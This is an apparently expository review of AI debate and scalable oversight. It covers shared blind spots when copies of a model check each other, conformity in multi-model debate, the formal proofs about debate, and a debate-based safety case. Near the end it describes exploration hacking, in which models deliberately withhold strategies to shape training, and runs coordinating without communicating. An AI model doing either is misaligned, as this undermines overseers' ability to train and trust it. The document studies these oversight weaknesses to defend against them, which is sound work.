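They measured how much a checker helps by supposing that the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. The gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's original accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers. Accuracy rises to 69% if the checker also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, and to 82% if it accepts only 30% of them.

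Lu and colleagues found that checkers from other model families generally brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking, even when the two models came from different families.

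Part of the reason may be that strong reasoning models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If the solver has already caught the errors it can notice, a copy is likely to miss the ones that remain. Better self-checking should therefore improve the answers while leaving fewer errors for a copy to catch as a critic.

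The gains from checking also varied by task, and were larger for Sudoku, logic problems and school mathematics than for factual questions. A finished Sudoku can be hard to produce but is easy to check against the rules, whereas checking a fact usually requires knowing it. If two copies have learned the same false date, nothing in the question itself will reveal the error. The answers to Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks and logic puzzles can also be tested by working through examples, which may be why copies did fairly well on them.

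But Lu and colleagues' result could also arise because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing than a weak model's, so that every checker accepts more of them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this with questions about medical images. Models judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, and the analysis controlled for how readily each model accepted wrong answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of the others. Models therefore seem to have particular trouble recognizing their own mistakes, even when they don't know the mistakes are theirs.

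Song's experiment tests what a designer can do about this problem with only two reviews. One review by a new session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Opus together found only 64 (42.7%).

This apparent advantage of mixing models may only reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which isn't a significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another family, scored no higher on Opus's work than Opus itself did. The best reviewer also depended on the material, since Opus scored highest on the programs but every reviewer from another family outscored it on the tutorials.

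Song acknowledges weaknesses in the records behind these figures. The original outputs of the Opus reviews no longer exist. The program that matched complaints to planted errors used Korean keywords, although many of the Opus reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of the errors that Opus found.

Even the mixed pair, Opus and GPT-5.4, didn't miss errors independently. If they had, they would have found about 96 of the 150 between them instead of 85. Some errors are just harder to find, so this doesn't prove that the two models share a blind spot. But a designer can't assume that two models will miss errors independently just because they come from different companies.

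Planted errors also can't show how large a blind spot is. According to Song's logs, Opus planted these errors itself and recorded the correct version of each, so it could recognise them all as mistakes. Measuring a model family's blind spot would require errors that its members made without noticing, and someone outside the family who could find them.

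## What happens when similar models argue until they agree

In a consensus debate, models are meant to argue until they agree, and they lose nothing by agreeing, whereas a critic in an oversight debate loses votes by letting a flaw pass. Consensus debate can work well when the models' errors are random, because most of the group will usually be right and can correct the rest. But when the models share an error, the majority may be wrong from the start.

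### Why a repeated answer wins

Estornell and Liu model what happens when a language model reads other models' answers. They suppose that a model answers a question $x$ by first inferring a concept $\theta$, such as the fact or rule that the question is about. Once a model with parameters $\phi$ has read the answers $z_1,\dots,z_n$, it gives each concept a weight proportional to

$$P(\theta\mid\phi)\,P(x\mid\theta,\phi)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta,\phi).$$

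The first two terms represent the model's output without the group, and the product is the group's influence. Suppose a model starts with odds of four to one in favor of the right concept over a wrong one, and each wrong answer it reads is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. One wrong answer cuts the odds to two to one, and a second makes them even. After five, the odds are eight to one in favor of the wrong concept.

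That would be reasonable if the five answers were independent. But copies often give the same answer for the same reason, and the product still counts all five in full.

Estornell and Liu prove that if the models are identical, the chance that another round of debate changes their most likely concept falls to zero as the group grows. If enough answers point to one concept, that concept alone determines what a model writes next, regardless of the question or the other answers. They also show that the group's expected accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception. They argue that adding models probably won't help because the new ones are likely to share it too.

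Some of these results are limits as the number of debaters grows very large, but most debates have fewer than a dozen. So Estornell and Liu also showed models eleven answers to a question and varied how many were the same randomly chosen answer. The more often that answer appeared, the more likely the models were to repeat it.

Their remedy is to change what the models read between rounds, in three ways:

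- Diversity pruning keeps the answers that differ most from one another, so that a majority can't drown out a minority by repetition.
- Quality pruning keeps the answers most relevant to the question.
- Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in each answer, refute them, and correct the answer with as few changes as possible.

Estornell and Liu tested the combination on models that are now old. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods, GPT-3.5 scored 61% alone, 63% in an ordinary debate among six copies, and 69% with the interventions. On arithmetic problems, the scores were 53%, 88% and 93%. Ordinary debate helped far more with arithmetic, probably because copies make different calculation mistakes but repeat the same popular falsehoods.

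Pruning can only keep an answer that some model has given. If every copy gives the same wrong answer, only the refutation step can help, and it needs a model that can recognise the error.

### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

Debaters can agree on a wrong answer even if it starts without a majority. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses an analogy with magnets to show how a slight leaning can grow. In a simple "spin model" of a magnet, each atom is an arrow that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat knocks it out of line. If the pull between the arrows is strong enough compared with the heat, nearly all of them end up pointing the same way, and a faint outside field can determine the direction.

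In a debate, each arrow is a model's choice between two answers. The pull is the model's tendency to conform, the outside field is its own bias, and the heat is its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Let $m$ be the group's average position, from $-1$ if everyone chooses one answer to $+1$ if everyone chooses the other. Leaving out random fluctuations, Okawa's equation amounts to

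$$m_{t+1}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{c\,m_t+b}{T}\right),$$

where $b$ is the bias, $T$ is the noise, and $c$ is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of other models that each one sees.

Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and $T$ is 1. Before any exchange, about 55% of the models choose the favoured answer. If $c$ is 0.5, the group settles at about 60%. If $c$ is 2, it settles at about 98%, although no individual model has become more biased. The behaviour changes sharply as $c/T$ passes 1 in a very large group, and more gradually in a small one.

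Okawa tested groups of models on choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should arrange the food. At low temperatures, weak biases grew into near-complete agreement within a few rounds, and higher temperatures prevented this. Groups that recommended investments at low temperatures also quickly agreed, choosing portfolios concentrated in American stocks, which earned lower returns.

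In the tests with no right answer, the models saw one another's choices but no arguments, so the results show the effect of conformity, not persuasion. Where a right answer exists, raising the temperature is a limited remedy. It weakens both the models' bias and their preference for the right answer, because the equation divides both by $T$.

When people talk to others who agree with them, they also move further in the direction they already lean. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even though people recorded them anonymously.

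### What talking adds to thinking again

A debate gives each model several chances to revise its answer, and revision alone may help. To isolate the effect of the exchange, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with solitary reflection in three small open-weight models. For each model, three copies answered each of 2,400 questions and then revised their answers over three rounds. In debate, the copies saw one another's previous answers and reasoning, while in reflection each saw only its own.

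Debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over a majority vote on the copies' first answers for both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.5 points, too small to be conclusive. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Some of the questions concern morals or safety, where the right answer is open to dispute, but on questions of knowledge and reasoning, Llama's copies still all agreed on a wrong answer 22.9% of the time after debate, compared with 11.0% after reflection.

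Debate mostly reinforced whichever answer was ahead. When the first majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups ended up unanimous on that answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama when the copies reflected alone. Longer debates left the copies with almost no independence. On questions where they had disagreed at first, the three copies were equivalent to 1.02–1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70–2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

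Batra and colleagues also made copies answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. When a copy changed its answer during debate, this immediate answer already matched its eventual one in 49–65% of cases, compared with 13–35% in reflection. The reasoning a copy writes after reading the others may therefore often justify a choice it has already made.

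The copies responded to each other's reasoning as well as to how many copies chose each answer. For Qwen, the others' reasoning with the answer removed had about twice as much influence as the answer alone. This helps when the reasoning is sound, but a copy is poorly equipped to resist a plausible mistake that it might have made itself.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used larger groups and harder questions. Ten copies of a model answered, revised twice and then voted. In the debates, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning. In one control, the copies revised alone. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether extra text has an effect whatever its topic.

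| Questions | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
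| Science, logic and accounting | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than the better control in every row, and significantly worse in the four rows that don't involve Llama. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as revising alone. Comparing debate only with a single unrevised answer would have hidden these shortcomings. Qwen's single answers scored only 25.6% on the mathematics problems, so debate would have seemed to more than double its accuracy.

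The groups failed in different ways. On 53% of the mathematics problems, at least one Ministral copy gave the right answer, but the group chose it on only 20.7%. Copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' answers, yet the copies also agreed with each other less than when they worked alone. Reading the other answers seems to have confused them more than it persuaded them. Qwen's groups rarely voted against a right answer that a copy still gave. They failed on 41.2% of the problems, and on 35.5% of all problems no copy gave the right answer in the last round, though some may have had it earlier and given it up.

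Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, sampled 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer and classified the failures by hand. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, at least one model had given the right answer but the final selection missed it. Because the sample included only failed debates, these figures don't show how often debates fail. Some of the 65 may also be errors the models would have made without debating, since the analysis had no control in which a model answered alone.

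Li and colleagues found that the standard form of consensus debate beat a single answer by 1 to 3 points on average for each of the five models they tested on text. A simple vote among five separate answers from the same model achieved most of that gain without any discussion, and debate ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.3 points better than the vote. Batra and colleagues found something similar. The result suggests that a designer who wants accuracy from copies of one model should usually begin with a vote.

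### Groups of different models

Mixing different models should help if the trouble is that copies think alike. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) calls it a "universal antidote" that consistently improves current methods. Okawa's theory also predicts a benefit, since models with different biases and different tendencies to conform are less likely to all shift in the same direction. In Okawa's test with GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, groups of three copies reached average positions between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on how strongly Okawa biased them. Groups with one of each model ranged from −0.5 to 0.2.

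But that test measured bias on a question with no right answer. When accuracy matters, adding different models to a group may also mean adding weaker ones. Li and colleagues compared mixed groups with groups of copies of a single model, using three debate methods on text and three on questions with images. The mixed groups beat the best group of copies in only one of the six comparisons and matched it in another. They always beat the worst group, often by a wide margin. Mixing therefore seems to protect a designer who doesn't know which model is best from choosing a poor one, but it brings little benefit to a designer who does know.

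Replacing some debaters with a weaker model can greatly reduce accuracy. In Estornell and Liu's experiments, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88% on arithmetic after an ordinary debate, while three copies of GPT-3.5 and three of the weaker Mistral scored 56%. According to Bertalanič and Fortuna, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that debate can lower accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because models give up right answers when the others push for different ones.

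Different models can also stop disagreeing almost at once. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers whether pieces of code were correct. Each gave a verdict alone, then saw the other six verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning and decided again. Unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in that round, while accuracy changed by less than one point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority. After two more rounds, every remaining wrong verdict was unanimous.

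Shu's controls suggest that conformity isn't the only cause of this agreement. When the models reconsidered without seeing one another's verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did in the full debate. When they saw the others' verdicts but not their reasoning, it rose 91.5% as much. Reconsidering alone doesn't always have this effect, since Batra and colleagues' copies kept much of their disagreement when they did so.

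Shu could follow only 291 of the original 600 pieces of code through every round, because at least one model failed to give a readable verdict on each of the others. The missing cases were disproportionately those on which the models had been most divided, so the experiment provides less evidence about hard cases than about easy ones. Even so, about two-thirds of the group's eventual errors had drawn some dissent before the exchange, a warning sign that was lost in the later verdicts. A designer can preserve it by recording each model's answer before it sees any other.

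### When the opponent can't agree for free

An oversight debate with assigned sides avoids the most typical failure of consensus debate, unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, because the two debaters must defend different answers. None of these experiments penalized debaters for giving in, as a zero-sum reward would, so we can't infer from their figures for wrong unanimity how often a debater rewarded for winning would abandon a good objection.

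They are more relevant to designs in which the critic may agree. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, most of the critic's mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions. The critic might have made some of these mistakes by itself, but Batra and colleagues' interrupted copies suggest that reading the solution may have caused others. A designer could test this by having the critic answer the question before it sees the proposer's work, then comparing that answer with its later verdict. If the critic was right at first but then approved a wrong solution, the exchange caused the mistake.

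Assigning sides is easiest when the organiser can list the possible answers, as in the car-wash question. For an open-ended problem, somebody first has to find the right answer, and on more than a third of the mathematics problems, no Qwen copy gave it in the last round.

Telling a model to oppose doesn't guarantee useful objections either. Li and colleagues tested a method that makes one model play devil's advocate against another. On text tasks, the method's average score was lower than that of a single answer from the same model for all five models, by 12.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7 for Qwen2.5-14B. They think forced opposition introduces misleading arguments, which weaker models are worse at resisting. The devil's advocate was told to object but wasn't rewarded for making sound objections. In an oversight debate, the critic is rewarded for any objection the judge accepts, so whether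 sound objections earn it more than misleading ones depends on the judge.

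## What the proofs about debate guarantee, and what they assume

The mathematical work on debate starts with how hard a question two debaters can settle if the judge never makes a mistake. The earliest proof also assumes that the debaters find every flaw, which rules out shared blind spots. Later proofs make weaker assumptions about the debaters, but they still assume at several points that errors are independent or rare.

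### How a simple judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fixed procedure, $H$, that reads a statement and returns true or false. It has to work in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows like some fixed power of the statement's length, such as its square, and doesn't double with every added symbol. If a debater offers a solution, such a judge can settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a Sudoku. If a second debater can reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a claim $x$ about the question $q$ that survives every reply $y$ from Bob:

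$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\;H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Here $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". Each further turn adds another of these symbols. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, although nobody could examine all possible games.

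Counting prime numbers illustrates the method. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are below 128. The right answer is 31, but she says 32 because she counts 91 as a prime. She then has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again.

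| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her figures for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–127 | 32 | 18 and 14 | 64–127 |
| 64–127 | 14 | 7 and 7 | 64–95 |
| 64–95 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 80–95 |
| 80–95 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 88–95 |
| 88–95 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 88–91 |
| 88–91 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 90–91 |
| 90–91 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 91 |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and then test one number. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Alice loses. Doubling the range adds one step, so a dispute about the primes below a trillion would take 40 steps.

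But Bob can do this only because he knows the right count for every range. If he also thinks 91 is prime, as a copy of Alice probably would, he gets 32 as well and has nothing to challenge. The judge then never checks 91, even though doing so would quickly reveal the mistake.

The theorem excludes this case by assumption. Its debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, so if a winning reply exists, Bob finds it. The judge can't be wrong either, because the designer can choose a judging procedure that fits the problem exactly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The result is valuable because it shows that a judge's inability to solve a problem doesn't by itself prevent the judge from supervising debaters who can.

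### Flaws that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried the method with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

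The dishonest debater first chooses a subclaim that would support the wrong answer and that an honest debater might make. Ideally, the subclaim has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater then defends it with more subclaims of the same kind. After enough repetitions, the argument contains false assumptions that can support almost anything, and even the debater who wrote it doesn't know where they are.

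Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody has factored. Quick tests show that it has prime factors smaller than itself without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number $X$ and claim that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which could also factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be a problem in practice, because the judge might learn that factoring is much harder than running the quick tests. In their physics debates, however, they found no such sign that distinguished dishonest arguments from honest ones.

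Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge can't reject a long argument just because the opponent suspects a flaw somewhere in it, since honest arguments can be long too and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint.

An obfuscated argument differs from a shared false belief because both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. But neither debater can find the faulty step, even though one of them created it on purpose. A model arguing against its own copy is presumably well placed to do this, because the copy probably can't find a flaw that the model can't find itself.

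Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify. They think this leaves out many things that experts know. An experienced doctor, for example, may have good reason to be 90% sure of a diagnosis but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

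### Making honest debate affordable

The 2018 proof also does not establish how much computation an honest debater needs to win, and it might be more than any real system could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, address this by assuming the debaters can write out their whole reasoning in steps that a careful person could check. The debaters then narrow their disagreement to a step the judge can examine.

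With this assumption, the honest debater needs to do little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can be expensive. A person would need to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences to give feedback on the whole contract.

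This works only when the full argument is short enough for the models to produce. If a model reaches a conclusion in a million steps that it can follow, but a person would need a trillion simpler steps, the honest debater couldn't feasibly write out all the simpler steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges who don't always give the same answer. They treat each response as an independent random draw, so asking repeatedly can average out the noise. But they define the right answer as the one the full reasoning would produce if it consulted human judgement wherever needed. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, debate is guaranteed to reproduce their mistake. They checked their main theorem about noisy judges with Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs, so the assumptions are more open to doubt than the mathematics.

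The proofs require the honest debater to recognise a bad step. In practice, each debater has to predict how a person would judge the step, and two copies of the same model will tend to make the same wrong predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that once the system is in use, developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. No person would then see a flaw that both copies miss.

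For purely mathematical questions, a limited judge can often check a single powerful prover without an opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the main theorems behind this fail when a computation has to consult human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula, but that competition between two provers can make up for this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless studies single-prover protocols for such computations. If these protocols become practical, the judge will no longer depend on what an opponent can see.

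### Paying Bob to admit that he doesn't know

In 2025 the same three researchers returned to obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The paper gives the debaters different jobs, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her case into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.
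4. Bob gives probabilities for the new subclaims. If they imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses. The stakes rise with each round.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob has to challenge the right one, and he fails nine times out of ten. Under the newer rules, he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. Alice's reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. Bob no longer has to find it, as long as he is honest about how likely each subclaim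 is to contain it.

The proof guarantees that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can stop her from gaining from wrong answers while using only moderately more computation than she does. That extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can include only a few. The proof also guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is "stable", meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion.

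Neither part guarantees that a copy of Alice will make a good Bob. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody could do in practice because it requires knowing the truth. The construction shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him. A copy that starts with Alice's false beliefs will give high probabilities to the same false subclaims, and only the human judgements in the last round can correct this.

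*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he is always close to his best reply to her current strategy. This is a sensible alternative to giving both debaters the same weights. If it works, the designer also gets a warning when the models can't break their arguments into stable subclaims that they can answer, because Alice's average reward will fall below a known threshold. But if Bob shares Alice's errors, he won't lower her reward, and the designer will get no warning of those errors.

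### When the evidence fails together

Stability is a reasonable thing to want from an argument. Scientists who combine many studies often test for it by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. But long chains of reasoning aren't stable, because one false step can overturn the conclusion.

The 2025 version of the paper offered a way to make them stable. For every human judgement that an argument needs, the debaters find several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Suppose there are $s$ pieces, where $s$ is odd, and each is wrong with probability $q$. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

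$$\sum_{k=(s+1)/2}^{s}\binom{s}{k}q^k(1-q)^{s-k},$$

which shrinks rapidly as $s$ grows if $q$ is below a half. Now suppose that all the pieces rest on the same assumption, which is false with probability $q$, and that nothing else can go wrong. Either every piece is right or every piece is wrong, so the majority is wrong with probability $q$, however many pieces there are.

In the table, $q$ is 10%. In the middle column, a shared cause makes all the pieces fail together 1% of the time, and the other errors are independent.

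| Pieces of evidence | Independent errors | A tenth of each piece's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 1.0% | 10% |

Even a small shared cause soon outweighs everything else. With 21 pieces, the correlation between any two is only 0.09, but the majority in the middle column is wrong about 7,000 times as often as it would be if errors were independent. The errors of Kohli's nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39.

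A judge who checks the pieces one at a time won't notice the difference, because each piece is wrong 10% of the time in all three columns. The 2025 version acknowledges that questions to the judge can't establish independence, and leaves open how to establish it in general. The danger is probably greatest when all the evidence comes from one model, or from several trained in similar ways.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, makes the same calculation for evidence that fails together. The calculation is correct, but the post wrongly claims that complete joint failure is the worst case. If each failure involves just over half of the pieces, in changing combinations, the same number of individual errors can make more majority votes wrong. With 21 pieces that are each wrong 10% of the time, the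 majority could be wrong up to 19% of the time.

A July 2026 revision of the paper acknowledges an error in the earlier main theorem and drops the majority vote. It measures stability with a number $\rho$. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is off by at most $\rho\epsilon$, whether or not the errors coincide. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a $\rho$ of 10, while one that needs a majority of 21 has a $\rho$ of about 1.9.

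Over $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With three levels, this is 1/10,000 for the argument that needs all ten subclaims and about 1/13 for the one that needs a majority. Training takes more debates to favour honest play when the reward for honesty is smaller. More evidence than necessary therefore still helps, but it can't reduce the error towards zero as it would if the pieces of evidence were independent.

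### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

The proofs so far assume that human judgement is correct except for random noise. Geoffrey Irving relaxed this assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He assumes that judges are consistently wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

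Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may change the judge's answers however he likes on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then at equilibrium Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that survives every such set of changes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and $\epsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. He wins if Alice's case depends on a single judgement, because he can change that one, but she wins if it needs a majority of 21 judgements, because he would have to change 11. It doesn't matter whether the judges' errors are correlated, because Bob can already change whichever ten answers hurt Alice most.

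This rule also seems to make an opponent trained the same way more useful. Bob only needs to see which of the judge's answers Alice's argument can't do without. He doesn't need to suspect that any are wrong, so he could do this even if he shared the false beliefs of Alice and the judge. But true claims with little support also lose. For instance, Alice's correct count of 31 primes would fail if Bob could change one answer about whether a number is prime.

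Irving points out that the rule is incomplete until somebody specifies which questions count towards the fraction. One option is to count the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters might steer the judge towards very unusual ones. If judges are wrong about every question of a type that makes up 0.1% of ordinary questions, their overall error rate could still be well under 1%, yet they would wrongly decide every debate that ended on a question of that type. The other option is to count the questions that come up in debates. Developers can observe those, but they would still have to assume that judges rarely get them wrong.

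In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\epsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise $\epsilon$ until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. That would set $\epsilon$ by how cautious they can be while still making progress, which may have little to do with how often judges are wrong.

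Wei Dai also raised a more basic difficulty. In this example, an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop replaces the human judge, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can change the oracle's answers to all the relevant ones. Alice then seems likely to lose unless she can prove her answer without the oracle. The reply didn't address this. The difficulty looks serious for any narrow question, since few of the questions people could ask will bear on it. Counting only closely related questions would limit how many answers Bob can change, but developers would then need to know how often judges are wrong about that subject.

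Making Bob stick to one set of questions is also difficult in practice. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, separately for each question, whether to reject the judge's answer. The copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began. Irving is less sure what the rule achieves when the debaters have limited computing power.

### What a safety case would still need

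A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) works out what one would require if it relied on the proofs about debate. The setting is a model that does AI research inside a company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

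- Training has brought the debaters close to the best play available in the game.
- When they play that well, their answers are wrong only a small fraction of the time.
- Continued training keeps the error rate from rising once the system is in use.
- The system can't do unacceptable harm with that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues think better techniques could make this a much stronger argument, but they say it "isn't that strong" with current ones. They leave the box for evidence of stability empty. Their argument also requires human judgements with limited systematic error, and a simulated judge that reproduces those judgements without adding much error. Developers could test people on mathematics, where the answers are known, but good judgement there may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

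The plan also relies on repetition. A version of the model debates each paper from the datacentre several times, and the company accepts it for use only if it passes every time. As with pieces of evidence, repetition helps much less if all the debates miss the same flaw. Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar risk that separate runs of the research system might coordinate without communicating, because they come from the same underlying model.

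The largest gap in the evidence about training concerns exploration. A model improves only when it tries strategies and training reinforces the ones that work. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, debaters might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Their rewards would level off, and training would appear to have reached its goal.

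The developer therefore needs evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One of their suggestions is to stop training Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But her reward would also stay the same if Bob shared her blind spot and more training didn't remove it, so the developer couldn't tell whether Alice's argument had no flaw or had one that Bob couldn't find.

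## Whether the judge credits the true side

A debater who finds a flaw and explains it clearly must still convince the judge. Judges have opinions before the debate starts, and a wrong opinion does more harm when the debaters share it. If only the judge is mistaken, one debater can argue for the truth with conviction, but if all three are mistaken, the debater assigned to the truth has to argue against its own belief to a judge who shares that belief.

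We can get a rough idea of the difference by adding the judge to the earlier Elo example, where defending the truth was worth 100 points and defending one's own belief was worth 150. Suppose a debater gains another 150 points when the judge already favours its side.

| What both debaters believe | What the judge believes | Lead of the true side | Chance that the truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | The truth | 400 | 91% |
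| The truth | A falsehood | 100 | 64% |
| A falsehood | The truth | 100 | 64% |
| A falsehood | The same falsehood | −200 | 24% |

Suppose also that the debaters would get 15% of questions wrong if asked alone, and so would the judge. On the questions the debaters get wrong, the judge credits the true side in 58% of debates if the judge's errors are independent of theirs, but in only 24% if the judge errs on the same questions. Over all questions, the figures are 83% with independent errors and 81% with shared errors, so a designer who measured only overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

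The points are invented, but they show which cases an experiment needs to separate. Most experiments on judges belong in the first two rows, because the debaters probably knew the right answer or had the evidence in front of them.

### Judges who haven't read the text

The first experiments dealt more with ignorance than with bias. They used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long passages such as science-fiction stories. Few people have a firm opinion about the plot of an obscure story, so the judges mostly lacked information rather than holding false beliefs.

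In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and her colleagues showed human judges, who didn't have full access to the passage, an argument for each of two answers. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, and neither did a second turn in which each side could respond to the other.

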